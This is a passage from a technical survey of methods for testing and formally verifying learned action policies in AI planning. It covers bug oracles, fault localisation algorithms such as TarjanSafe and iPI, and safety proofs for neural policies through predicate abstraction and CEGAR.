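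Eniser and colleagues define "easier" so that the argument also works when outcomes are random. A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy, some policy does at least as well from t as the first does from s, whichever random events occur. Write F(s) for the tested policy's probability of failing from s, and F*(s) for the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If t relaxes s and F(t) > F(s), then

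F(t) > F(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t),

so the policy fails from t more often than necessary.

In the Highway simulation, a car on a two-lane road must avoid others. To check a state in which the policy crashes, the oracle adds another car at a safe distance and runs the policy again, trying up to 500 such changes. If the policy avoids a crash in one of these harder situations, the original crash was avoidable. When the policy succeeds, the oracle instead removes cars and looks for a crash, which would also be avoidable. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails in one situation will rarely succeed in a much harder one. A person has to design them, but this takes little expertise. In the other two environments, the researchers lowered the ground beneath a landing spacecraft and smoothed the terrain for a walking robot.

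Highway is small enough for exact calculation, so it is a good test of the method. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes updated experiments in which exact calculation found an average of 650 bugs among the test states and the relaxation oracle found 632. In the spacecraft environment, the researchers took every state from which the policy crashed and searched for up to 15 minutes for a way to avoid the crash. They found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, mainly because the random actions used to create test states had already left the craft with no way to avoid crashing.

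### Deriving the comparisons from the model

With a planning model, a program can work out which states are easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, use a dominance function D, which compares the optimal costs of two states and guarantees that

V(t) ≤ V(s) − D(s, t).

If D(s, t) is 3, then t is at least 3 units cheaper to solve than s. A negative value is useful too: if D(s, t) is −4, then t may be harder, but by at most 4. Since V(s) is never greater than T(s), it follows that t is a bug whenever

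T(s) − D(s, t) < T(t).

Two states of the dock robot, s and t, might differ only in the position of one container, which is already at its destination in s and at another dock in t. From t, the robot can first do everything it would do from s, then drive to the container, take it, drive to its destination and put it down. That takes at most four extra actions. If the policy needs 10 actions from s and 17 from t, then t is a bug, because 14 would have been enough.

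The program computes D by splitting the state variables into groups, finding a guaranteed value for each group and adding these values. It does this once per task, before testing starts. The simplest oracle then alters one variable of a test state at a time and runs the policy from up to ten altered states. This oracle generally confirmed few bugs, partly because ASNets policies are slow to run.

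A better version stores the lowest known cost for every state that testing has visited. Each new run of the policy can lower the stored costs of many other states through D, so a run from one state may expose a bug at a state tested earlier. A short search can supply further costs. The following table gives the share of test states that different oracles reported as bugs in three of the nine domains. A* searches for an optimal plan within a time limit.

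| Oracle | Gripper | Satellite | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored costs only | 32.9% | 52.7% | 3.8% |
| Stored costs and a search of up to 1,000 states | 84.0% | 53.1% | 25.5% |
| A* | 83.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Stored costs, short search, Aras and a fast planner | 84.1% | 58.1% | 32.6% |

In Satellite, comparing states without search confirmed almost as many bugs as A*. In Storage it confirmed few, so the value of the comparisons depends heavily on the domain. Their main advantage was speed. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, the search-based oracle eventually found more bugs than the stored-cost oracle, but it needed over half an hour to catch up.

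### Comparing the policy with other policies

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with the intermediate versions produced during its training, so no extra policies have to be trained. If an earlier version reaches the goal from a state s with a lower total action cost, or reaches it when the tested policy does not, s is a bug in the tested policy.

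Versions of the policy that do worse overall can also help. Suppose the tested policy reaches the goal through a state m, and another version finds a shorter route to m but then gets stuck. Following the second version to m and the tested policy from there beats both. To find such combinations, the oracle stores the lowest known cost of reaching the goal from each state, and when it finds a lower one, it updates the earlier states in the recorded runs. It also uses the fact that a bug late in a deterministic run makes every earlier state in that run a bug, since the agent could follow the same path and improve only the last part.

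Sievers and colleagues chose 20 competitors from one training process and ran up to five per test state, preferring those that had exposed the most bugs so far. Of the Blocksworld test states from which the tested policy had failed to reach the goal, the extended comparison oracle confirmed 35% as bugs. The best earlier oracle, which combines dominance with search, confirmed 48%, and the two together confirmed 75%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparison confirmed only 6%, while the earlier oracle confirmed 73%. Comparison probably did poorly there because the competitors had the same weakness as the tested policy. Ten policies together solved 8 of the 43 Sokoban tasks, only one more than the tested policy solved alone.

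One remedy is to train competitors for testing. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a tool called Delta that does this, and compares three ways of training the competitors. The best method exposed an average of 2,518 cases of suboptimal behaviour per environment across five environments. In Mountain Car, a task about driving an underpowered car up a hill, the best method exposed three times as many cases as the worst.

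### Checking whether the task was solvable at all

The most direct approach is to give the agent's task to a planner as well. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called AIProbe that does this. Like the differential version of adaptive stress testing, AIProbe compares two systems on the same input. It creates 10,000 tasks by varying the settings of an environment, such as the number and position of obstacles. A planner then searches for a solution to each task by trying out actions in the simulator. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds that no solution exists, AIProbe records an environment error, and the remedy is to change the environment instead of the agent.

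In Lava, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent failed in about 6,800 of the 10,000 tasks, and all the tasks it failed were unsolvable. This agent plans with an accurate model, so a sound method should report no agent errors. When the agent's model lacked the information about lava, AIProbe found about 2,140 agent errors. In another task, where three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding, AIProbe attributed about 98 failures to the agents and 48 to the environment.

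A verdict that a task was solvable is more reliable than a verdict that it was unsolvable. A plan that works in the simulator proves the task solvable, but failing to find a plan proves it unsolvable only if the search covered every possibility, and AIProbe's main search tries a random sample of action sequences. Mehta and colleagues therefore follow an unsuccessful search with breadth-first search, which is exhaustive if it has enough time. It did not have enough time in the game Flappy Bird. With 30 minutes per task, breadth-first search by itself showed only 20 of 10,000 tasks to be unsolvable, while AIProbe reported 817, so it is unclear what supports the other 800 or so. AIProbe also reached no verdict on about 7,700 Flappy Bird tasks.

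### False alarms and missed bugs

An oracle that reports a bug only when it has found a better solution should never raise a false alarm in a deterministic task with a correct model. Random outcomes weaken this guarantee, because the better solution may depend on hindsight. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors, and a coin flip then locks one of them. Every policy fails half the time, so there is no bug. But if a tester fixes the result of the coin flip to repeat a run, then whenever the agent picks the locked door, another policy would have picked the open one. The oracle could then wrongly report a bug.

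Eniser and colleagues call such a case a seed-bug, after the random seed that fixes the outcomes, and use it as a fast substitute for a true bug. In their spacecraft environment, a check based on failure probabilities confirmed 98% of the seed-bugs that their basic oracle reported. In Highway, checking for a seed-bug took 0.4 seconds per state, while comparing failure probabilities took 10 seconds.

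That slower check can report bugs that do not exist, because it estimates each probability from only 30 runs. Suppose that even the best policy fails half the time from some state, and that harder versions of the state are no more dangerous. By chance, a harder version will then appear safer in about 45% of comparisons. Since the oracle may make up to 500 comparisons for one state, it would almost certainly report a false bug. The Highway total stayed just below the exact one, so there is no sign of many false alarms there. Still, a tester who relies on such estimates should require a statistically significant difference before reporting a bug.

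The better solution may also use information that the agent lacks. For example, AIProbe's planner can avoid lava that the altered agent cannot perceive. Someone could prevent this failure by designing the agent differently, but perhaps no policy with the same inputs could avoid it. The framework of Steinmetz and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the policy sees the whole state.

Missed bugs are much more common than false alarms. Lookahead confirmed fewer than one in five of the bugs in VisitAll, and comparing related policies tends to miss the failures they share. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a policy that crashes in every situation still satisfies the relation that it should do no worse in an easier one. A failure that an oracle does not confirm as a bug may therefore still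 have been avoidable. Showing that it was unavoidable requires a proof that the state was unsafe or the task unsolvable.

### When testing and training have different goals

If the testing objective is the same as the training objective, a bug means that training fell short of that objective. Steinmetz and colleagues expect the two objectives to differ in many cases. For example, a driving policy learns to balance several aims, including a short travel time, and nobody expects it to be optimal on all of them. Avoiding crashes is a minimum requirement, so it makes sense to test for it separately.

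A policy can then have a bug even if training went well. The faster driving style from the first section, which occasionally crashes, has no bug under its training objective, but its start state is a bug under the safety objective if a crash-free policy exists. Further training with the same reward would not remove the crashes, so the designers would have to change the reward or otherwise restrict the policy.

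Conversely, the better policy may be useless, since standing still counts as safe. Being able to stand still safely is enough to make (1, 0) a safety bug, even if the tested policy fails there only because it is trying to get somewhere. A stricter objective requires the truck to reach position 10 and stop there without ever passing it. The state (1, 0) is still a bug under this objective, because the truck could accelerate once, slow to speed 1 if it surges, continue at that speed to position 10 and then brake.

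## Which decision was at fault, and how does an algorithm decide?

A tester who knows that a state is a bug still doesn't know which decision to change. In the truck's failing run, three states are bugs, but only the decision in the last one did harm. The harmful decision is harder to find in longer runs. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, mention a policy that stops at a red light 17 times before it decides to drive too fast, so whoever repairs it has to find one bad decision among many good ones. Steinmetz and colleagues left this problem open, and Jain and colleagues solved it for safety by adding a step after the search for failing runs and the confirmation of bugs.

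### The decision that gives up the guarantee

A decision is a fault if the state is safe but at least one outcome of the chosen action is unsafe. The table applies this definition to each decision in the truck's failing run.

| State | Decision | Possible outcomes | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | faster | (2, 1) safe; (3, 2) safe | no |
| (2, 1) | faster | (4, 2) safe; (5, 3) safe | no |
| (4, 2) | faster | (7, 3) safe; (8, 4) unsafe | yes |
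| (8, 4) | slower | (11, 3) fail state | no, already unsafe |

Going faster at (4, 2) is a fault even though the usual outcome, (7, 3), is safe. Before the decision, it was possible to guarantee that the truck would stop in time. Afterwards, stopping in time depends on there being no surge. The definition does not take into account how likely the surge is, so a one-in-a-million risk of a crash counts the same as a certain crash.

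The other failing run from (1, 0) has a different fault. It goes through (3, 2), where the policy also chooses "faster", and a surge takes the truck to (7, 4), from which it cannot stop. A tester who analyses only one of these runs therefore finds only one of the two faults.

A single run can also contain several faults. Suppose the truck starts at (1, 2) and never surges. The policy first goes faster, which is a fault because a surge would lead to the unsafe state (5, 4). Without a surge, the truck reaches (4, 3), which is still safe, so this fault does no harm on this run. The policy then goes faster again, which is a second fault because both outcomes are unsafe.

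If a failing run starts in a safe state, it must contain at least one fault, because at some step it passes from a safe state to an unsafe one. So if every start state is safe, a policy without faults is safe. This condition holds in 12 of the 13 benchmark domains that Cascioli and colleagues used. The exception is an icy version of the one-way line, in which the truck may slip past its packages whatever the policy does. Even there, they found 23 faults in one instance, because a run can return from an unsafe state to a safe one by luck and then enter an unsafe one again. They also found a failing run with no fault.

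Removing a fault is not always desirable. Cascioli and colleagues point out that a policy may have to cross a road to reach its goal, at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. If staying put were safe, a worst-case analysis that includes meteorites would count the crossing as a fault. They therefore think every fault needs fixing only if the user puts safety first whenever it is possible.

### Why the analysis starts at the end of the run

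To check a decision, an algorithm must determine whether the state is safe and whether the action's outcomes are safe. Confirming a bug only requires finding one safe policy, but confirming a fault also requires proving that some outcome is unsafe, meaning that no policy is safe from that outcome onward.

Jain and colleagues work backwards through the run and store each verdict. In the truck's run, the analysis first finds that (8, 4) is unsafe, then that (4, 2) is safe, because braking works. Since going faster at (4, 2) could lead to (8, 4), that decision is a fault. The analysis continues to (2, 1) and (1, 0), because there could be further faults. One of the two outcomes at (2, 1) is (4, 2), which already has a verdict, so only (5, 3) still has to be checked. Working forwards would give the same answers, but a search from an early state often has to examine the later ones anyway.

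We still need a way to decide whether a given state is safe. The formula for V in the first section defines the answer, but applying it to every state requires listing them all. Jain and colleagues tried this standard method, called value iteration, and it almost always ran out of memory while building the list. The alternatives avoid listing all the states or work through them in a better order.

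### TarjanSafe: looking for a loop without failures

TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues designed for this problem, is a depth-first search: it follows one line of actions and outcomes as far as it can before going back to try another. It examines a state as follows:

1. If the state is a fail state, or the search has already proved it unsafe, report "unsafe". If it is a goal, or the search has already proved it safe, report "safe".
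2. Otherwise, pick an action and examine every state it can lead to. If one of these is already on the path under examination, accept it for now, because the policy has closed a loop.
3. If every outcome passes, report "safe". If any outcome is unsafe, try the next action.
4. If no action is left, store the state as unsafe.

Suppose the search tries "slower" first. From (4, 2), it reaches (5, 1) and then (5, 0), where "slower" leaves the truck at (5, 0). This loop shows that (4, 2) is safe, after the search has examined three states. From (8, 4), all three actions lead straight to fail states, so the search reports "unsafe" almost immediately. From (5, 4), where failure is three steps away if the truck brakes, the search rules out every action after examining only five states on the track.

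A "safe" verdict that relies on a loop is provisional, because it depends on an earlier state that the search has not finished examining. If that state turns out to be unsafe, the verdict may be wrong. TarjanSafe therefore waits until it has finished a whole group of states that can all reach one another, and then stores "safe" only for the state through which it entered the group. It is named after Robert Tarjan, whose 1972 algorithm it uses to detect these groups.

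Waiting to store verdicts can make TarjanSafe's search take exponentially long. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with a start state, d layers of two states each, and a final state. Every state has a single action, which leads from the start to either state in the first layer, from each layer to either state in the next, from the last layer to the final state, and from there back to the start. There are no fail states, so every state is safe. But all the states belong to one large group, so TarjanSafe cannot store any verdict until it has finished with the start state. Until then, it examines a state again whenever it arrives by a new route. There are 2d + 2 states and 2^d routes from the start to the final state, so with 30 layers the search follows more than a billion routes through 62 states.

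### LRTDP and LAO*: borrowing from probabilistic planning

Planning researchers already had algorithms for MDPs that avoid examining the whole state space. *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, by Bonet and Hansen, explains two that Jain and colleagues adapted. Both keep an estimated value for each state they have visited and choose the action that currently looks best.

LAO* works through all the states that the currently best-looking policy can reach. It adds successors where the policy is still incomplete and updates the values on its way back to the start. LRTDP instead runs simulated trials, updating the value of each state it passes through. After a trial, it goes back over the visited states in reverse order and labels a state "solved" if its value and the values of all states the policy can reach from it have settled. Later trials stop when they reach a solved state.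 LRTDP adds these labels to an older algorithm, RTDP, and Bonet and Geffner's *Labeled RTDP* reports that they made it converge orders of magnitude faster.

These algorithms normally minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal. To decide safety, Jain and colleagues gave fail states a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and replaced the average over outcomes with the worst outcome. With this change, the usual proof that the values converge to the right answer no longer applies. Bonet and Hansen explain that the proof requires any policy that might never reach the goal to have infinite cost from some state. In the safety problem, cycling through states has zero cost and may be the right thing to do.

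The values must therefore start at 0 so that they settle at the smallest solution, as with the truck standing at (10, 0). Starting at 0 also leaves the algorithm with no advance estimate of which states are dangerous. This may not matter much, because Bonet and Geffner found that LRTDP often converged faster than value iteration even without useful initial estimates.

### Propagating unsafety backwards

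A different approach starts from the failures and ignores the state in question until the end. Let U₀ be the set of fail states. Each round adds the states in which every action has a bad outcome:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ ∪ {s : every action in s has an outcome in Uᵢ}.

When a round adds no states, the set contains exactly the unsafe states. Every state outside the set has an action whose outcomes are all also outside it, so a policy that always picks such an action never fails.

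This is the standard way to solve the two-player game from the first section, which is known as a reachability game. *Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) gives the proof and shows that a winning player never needs to remember earlier moves, so it is enough to consider policies that look only at the current state. It also shows that the time needed is proportional to the size of the graph. An efficient implementation keeps a reversed copy of the graph and looks up which states lead to the newly added ones, instead of checking every state in every round. Schmalz and Jain adapted such an algorithm to planning tasks under the name Prop-U.

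An algorithm that is linear in the size of the graph is still slow if the graph is enormous. If we cap the truck's speed at 20, there are 231 states on the track, of which 185 are unsafe. Backward propagation has to find all 185, starting from the even larger number of fail states beyond the track, whereas the search above needed only three states to show that (4, 2) is safe. Each additional package multiplies the number of fail states, because a truck that has left the track has failed wherever the packages are.

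Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) offer a possible remedy. A BDD is a compact graph that represents a large set of states, so an algorithm can process the whole set without listing its members. For a given action, the states that might lead into the set U are those that satisfy

(the action applies in s) and (for some outcome s′ of the action, s′ is in U).

The algorithm computes this condition for each action and combines the results. A small BDD can represent a failure condition such as "the truck is past the end of the track". But in Schmalz and Jain's experiments, the BDDs grew so quickly that the algorithm ran out of memory after a few backward steps. Their plain version ran out even earlier, while listing the fail states.

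### iPI: repairing a candidate policy

Schmalz and Jain wanted an algorithm that stops as soon as it finds a safe policy and never takes time exponential in the number of states. They used a form of policy iteration, which improves a complete policy in rounds. The basic version starts with any policy and checks the states that policy can reach. It marks a state as unsafe if every action there has an outcome already known to be unsafe. If it encounters no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it marks the start state, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, it builds a new policy that avoids the known unsafe states where possible and begins another round.

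Each unsuccessful round marks at least one new state, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of states. In such a round, some path under the policy leads from the unmarked start state to a marked state. Somewhere on this path, an unmarked state is followed by a marked one. The policy takes such a step only when every action in the unmarked state has a known unsafe outcome, so the round marks that state too.

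The improved version, iPI, builds and checks the policy in a single pass. It tries the actions in a fixed order and abandons an action as soon as it finds an unsafe outcome. Unlike TarjanSafe, it examines each state at most once per round, so it settles the layered task with 30 layers in one round of 62 states.

The rounds are still necessary because a single pass can accept a bad policy. Suppose state A's only action leads either to state B or to a failure, and B's only action leads back to A. If the pass reaches B from A, it provisionally accepts B because A is still under examination. It then finds the possible failure and marks A unsafe. If the start state has another action that leads to B, the pass may now choose it, even though B leads to A. The next round corrects this mistake.

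The table gives the growth in running time that Schmalz and Jain derive. Here n is the number of states, m is the number of actions (counted separately for each state), and b is the largest number of outcomes of any action. The best case assumes that a safe policy exists. If none exists, all three algorithms can finish in one or two steps with luck.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
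| TarjanSafe | Number of states the smallest safe policy can reach | Exponential, at least 2^m |
| Prop-U | Number of fail states | b × m |
| iPI | Number of states the smallest safe policy can reach | b × m × n |

The exact bound for TarjanSafe looks slightly too high. The layered task has m = 2d + 2, so it has 2^d = 2^(m/2 − 1) routes, which is less than 2^m but still exponential. More importantly, all these bounds are stated in terms of the number of states and actions, which itself grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 80 variables can each take 70 values, there are more than 10^147 combinations, and an algorithm that has to visit them all is useless even if it visits each only once. In practice, how early the search can stop matters most.

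### Staying close to the learned policy

Jain and colleagues also studied whether a policy can avoid failure while departing from the learned policy only a few times. A state is r-safe if some safe policy departs from the learned policy at most r times along any run from that state. With no limit on r, this is ordinary safety.

The truck at (1, 0) is 1-safe. The new policy follows the old one except at (3, 2) and (4, 2), where it brakes:

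- From (4, 2), braking leads to (5, 1), where the old policy brakes as well and stops the truck at position 5.
- From (3, 2), braking leads to (4, 1). The old policy then goes faster, reaching (6, 2) or (7, 3), and brakes in time from either.

The new policy changes the decisions in two states, but no run passes through both, so each run departs from the old policy at most once. Standing still at (1, 0) would also be safe, but it would override the old policy at every step and so exceed any finite limit on departures.

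To apply the MDP algorithms, Jain and colleagues charge 1 for each departure and r + 1 for a failure. The lowest worst-case cost J from a state satisfies

J(s) = r + 1, if s is a fail state;

J(s) = 0, if s is a goal;

J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′) ], otherwise,

where c(s, a) is 0 if a is the learned policy's choice and 1 if it is not. A state is r-safe exactly when J(s) is at most r. TarjanSafe handles the limit by giving each search a budget of departures. For every state, it stores the smallest budget that was enough and the largest that was not.

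A small r helps identify bugs that may be easier to repair, because if a state is 1-safe, changing one decision per run would prevent the failure. But limiting r can also hide bugs. From (0, 4), the truck's policy always fails, but braking twice, to (3, 3) and then (5, 2), would save it. A search with r = 1 misses this bug because it allows only one departure from the policy. A "fault" found with a finite r may also be harmless, because the outcome treated as unsafe could be safe with more departures.

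Jain and colleagues considered counting all the changed decisions in the policy instead of only those along a single run. Preliminary experiments showed that this took far too much computation.

### How fast the algorithms decided

Jain and colleagues tested the algorithms on up to 1,000 states per benchmark instance, taken from the failing runs that their guided fuzzing had found. Each algorithm had 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per state. Every algorithm except value iteration decided almost all states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall. LRTDP was consistently a little slower, but did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe.

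Restricting r to 1 or 2 did not make confirming bugs faster, and the search confirmed far fewer of them. TarjanSafe usually proves a state safe by finding a loop, but with a finite r the loop cannot contain a departure, since each repetition would use up another departure. The restricted search therefore has to look for a more complicated solution, which may not exist. Proving that a state is not 1-safe was almost always much faster than proving it unsafe, because the search has fewer policies to rule out, but a state that is not 1-safe may still be safe.

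In the fault analysis, each algorithm processed a complete failing run and kept its stored verdicts from one state to the next. TarjanSafe was again faster than LRTDP and much faster than LAO*. It found faults in 86% of the runs, nearly always exactly one per run. The restricted versions found several faults per run much more often. Jain and colleagues do not explain the remaining 14%, which could include runs that began in an unsafe state and runs for which the analysis exceeded its time or memory limit.

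A policy can have many faults even with one fault per run. Cascioli and colleagues applied the same tools to tree ensembles, policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees. While repeatedly repairing and re-testing these policies, they found one fault in a blocksworld instance and 14,185 in one version of the two-way line. The analyses that finished took between 35 seconds and about an hour per instance.

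Schmalz and Jain then compared iPI with TarjanSafe on larger versions of most of these benchmarks, with up to 80 integer variables whose values went up to 70. The iPI variants decided almost all states within a second. On the existing benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe did not differ significantly.

To show where iPI and TarjanSafe differ, Schmalz and Jain added a version of the game Flappy Bird. The bird moves up or down at each step and may also move right. When it reaches the right edge, it returns to the left, so a safe policy has to avoid the obstacles forever. As in the layered task, a huge number of routes pass through the same states and form one large group. On safe states, iPI's running time grew exponentially more slowly than TarjanSafe's. On unsafe states, there was no significant difference, because the search could rule out the start state before following all the routes.

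They also varied the order in which iPI tries the actions. The order in which the model lists them was fastest, although it might seem better to start with the learned policy's preferences, since that policy is usually right. All the orders led to an answer quickly, so the difference in speed came from the time spent sorting or shuffling the actions.

Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for this problem, but they compared it directly only with TarjanSafe, not with LRTDP, which had done well on the hardest unsafe states, or with modern planners for non-deterministic tasks. Such planners compute a policy that reaches a goal, but a simple conversion makes them applicable by adding an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action and turning fail states into traps with no way out. Assuming fairness, a policy that avoids the traps will eventually reach the artificial goal,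 so a solution exists exactly when the original state is safe. However, the benchmarks are written in JANI and most planners take PDDL as input, so a comparison would first require translating between the two.

### Why deciding safety can be easier than planning well

In earlier work on testing for the lowest cost, by contrast, finding the best plan was often infeasible, and Sievers and colleagues still describe designing test oracles for that setting as a major challenge. Finding a plan with ten actions does not show that ten is the minimum, so an optimal planner has to rule out every shorter plan. A search for safety can stop at the first safe policy, even a slow or pointless one. That policy also doesn't have to reach the goal, which may require a long and precise sequence of actions.

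To prove a state unsafe, the search must still rule out every action. This is quick if failure follows soon after safety is lost, as it does for the truck. Schmalz and Jain found that in their benchmarks, the algorithms rarely had to look far ahead to do this.

Both advantages depend on the environment. A truck can stop and a pole can stay balanced, so a short loop is often enough to keep the agent safe. The test states of Jain and colleagues also came from runs that ended in failure, which probably made short proofs of unsafety more common than they would be elsewhere. Tasks could be much harder if safety requires a long series of precise actions, or if a mistake leads to failure only hundreds of steps later. In chess, for example, a position can be lost long before checkmate, and proving that it is lost may require examining a vast number of replies.

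The icy one-way line may be a mild example of this difficulty. Its start states are unsafe, so a search from them cannot end early by finding a safe loop. In one of the larger instances, Cascioli and colleagues' fault analysis ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine before identifying any faults.

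## Can search prove that a learned policy never fails?

To prove a policy safe, an analysis has to show that the policy can't reach a fail state from any start state, whatever the outcomes of its actions. In a small task, a program can run the policy from each start state and follow every possible outcome. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann tried this in four domains. The program took under a second per policy in Racetrack, but it ran out of memory in the other three domains because the policies could reach too many states.

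A proof for a larger task has to cover many states at once, so it must establish what the network does in all of them. This is hard even for a single decision. In the networks that Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann verified, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two layers of 64 neurons have up to 2^128 combinations of these cases, and a run can contain many decisions.

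### Proving a truck policy safe by hand

The truck's original policy can fail. A more careful policy selects "faster" only if p is below 5 and v is below 2, and otherwise selects "slower". The truck may start anywhere on the track at speed 0 or 1. The table shows what one step of this policy does.

| Before the step | Action | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| v = 3 and p at most 7 | slower | v = 2 and p at most 9 |
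| v = 2 and p at most 9 | slower | v = 1 and p at most 10 |
| v at most 1 and p from 5 to 10 | slower | v = 0 and p unchanged |
| v at most 1 and p at most 4 | faster | v = 1 and p at most 5, or v = 2 and p at most 6, or v = 3 and p at most 7 |

Every start state satisfies "v at most 1 and p at most 10". After each step, the truck satisfies this condition, "v = 2 and p at most 9", or "v = 3 and p at most 7". None of the three conditions permits a position above 10, so the truck can never fail, however often it surges.

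Verification researchers call such a set of states an inductive invariant. It contains every start state and no fail state, and no step of the policy leads out of it. Finding one for the truck was easy because its policy is a short rule. A neural network has no such rule, so a program has to find a suitable set and check that none of the network's steps lead out of it.

### Grouping states by yes-or-no conditions

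Policy predicate abstraction, introduced by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, starts from a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates. It groups states for which the same predicates are true. It then connects group A to group B if the policy's action in at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. Every run of the policy follows these connections, so if no path leads from a group with a start state to a group with a fail state, the policy is safe.

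For the truck, suitable conditions are "p at most k" for k = 4, 7, 9 and 10, and "v at most k" for k = 1, 2 and 3. They divide the positions into five ranges and the speeds into four, which makes 20 groups. Under the careful policy, the search reaches only nine of them. Together, these nine contain exactly the states that satisfy one of the three conditions in the hand proof, so the search has found the same invariant.

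A path to a fail state does not prove that the policy fails. The path may enter a group at one state and leave it from another, although no real run goes from the first to the second. With too few conditions, the method therefore reports failures that cannot happen.

### One copy of the network per query

Suppose the program needs to know whether the policy can go from "on the track with speed at most 1" to "on the track with speed 3". It asks whether any whole numbers satisfy all of the following:

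- p ≤ 10 and v ≤ 1 (the truck is in the first group);
- v′ = v + 2 and p′ = p + v′ (it goes faster and surges);
- p′ ≤ 10 and v′ = 3 (it ends up in the second group);
- the network's score for "faster" at (p, v) is higher than its scores for "hold" and "slower".

The last line requires an equation for every neuron. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can answer the whole query. Each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the policy's runs are.

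Bounded model checking, a standard alternative, tests whether a complete run of a given length leads to failure, so it cannot prove a policy safe for longer runs. Its query needs a copy of the network for every step, so a ten-step query for a network with 128 hidden neurons contains 1,280 of them. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann built a simple version for comparison. It found failures within one to three steps but could not check long runs. With the largest networks, it got no further than four steps in Blocksworld within 12 hours, and it did not complete a single step in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle.

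Even queries with one copy of the network were too slow for a general-purpose solver. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann therefore used Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, which treats whole numbers as real numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, the original query has none either. If it finds one that puts the truck at position p = 4.5, their program splits the query into one with p ≤ 4 and another with p ≥ 5. It keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every branch. This gave exact answers and took only slightly longer than accepting Marabou's approximate ones.

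### Why a middling number of conditions is cheapest

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann chose the conditions by hand and measured the running time as they added more. It was usually lowest with an intermediate number of conditions. With few conditions, each group covers a large region of the network's inputs, and the solver has to consider many combinations of neuron behaviour. Adding conditions makes the regions smaller and the queries easier. It also removes connections that existed only because the groups were coarse, so the search reaches less of the graph. Eventually, though, the number of groups grows so fast that the running time rises again.

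In the version of Blocksworld tested, a move can fail, and each failure raises the recorded cost of moving that block. The method needed the least computation when it used every condition except those about costs, which have little bearing on safety. The remaining conditions made up 40% and 56% of the full list for the two task sizes, and with them the method proved the policies safe from all start states. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the conditions distinguished every state, so grouping gave no benefit.

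With enough conditions, verifying a policy was even faster than applying predicate abstraction to the task with no policy at all. A fixed policy takes only one action in each state, and the analysis can leave out states the policy never visits. This saved more time than the network queries took, although the networks were small.

### Finding the conditions automatically

Vinzent and colleagues removed the need to choose conditions by hand. They used counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which starts with no conditions and adds them whenever it encounters a failure that cannot really happen. Their version works as follows:

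1. Group the states by the current conditions and search for a path from a start state's group to a fail state's group. If there is none, report "safe".
2. Ignoring the policy, look for a real run from a start state to a fail state that uses the same actions and outcomes as the path.
3. If such a run exists, call the network on each of its states. If the network selects the same actions, report "unsafe".
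4. If the run does not exist or the network disagrees with it, add conditions and begin again.

When no real run exists in step 2, the problem is in the transitions. Suppose the only condition for the truck so far is "p at most 10". The states then form two groups, the whole track and the fail states, and braking connects them because a truck at (10, 3) brakes to (12, 2). But a truck that starts at speed 0 or 1 stops as soon as it brakes, so no start state leads to failure this way. CEGAR computes what must hold before braking for the truck to end up past position 10. This is p + v − 1 ≥ 11, so CEGAR adds the condition "p + v is at least 12", which separates (10, 3) from the start states.

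When a real run exists but the network would choose a different action somewhere along it, the false alarm comes from the policy's choices. Suppose the conditions distinguish speeds but not positions on the track, and the path consists of "faster" with a surge, then "slower", then failure. Step 2 finds the run (7, 1), (10, 3), (12, 2), which the truck could make, but the careful policy brakes at (7, 1). The connection for "faster" exists only because the same group contains other states, such as (4, 1), where the policy goes faster.

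CEGAR fixes this with witness splitting. The witness is the solver's example of a state where the policy makes the required choice, here (4, 1). CEGAR compares it with (7, 1) and adds conditions that separate the two. They differ only in position, so the new condition is "p is above 4", which happens to be exactly where the policy changes its behaviour. If the solver had returned (2, 1) instead, the new condition would have been "p is above 2", and CEGAR might have needed more rounds to find the boundary.

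Step 3 checks only one run, so it can miss another start state from which the same actions lead to failure. A complete check would need a query with a copy of the network for every step, and the method is designed to avoid such queries. Vinzent and colleagues prove that CEGAR still reaches the right answer eventually. Each round separates at least two states that were in the same group, and there are only finitely many states.

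Witness splitting adds a condition for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network's decision does not depend on that variable. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues used the solver to find the variables that affect the decision and split only on those. This sometimes made verification faster, but none of the variants they tried was consistently best.

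### Results against a general model checker

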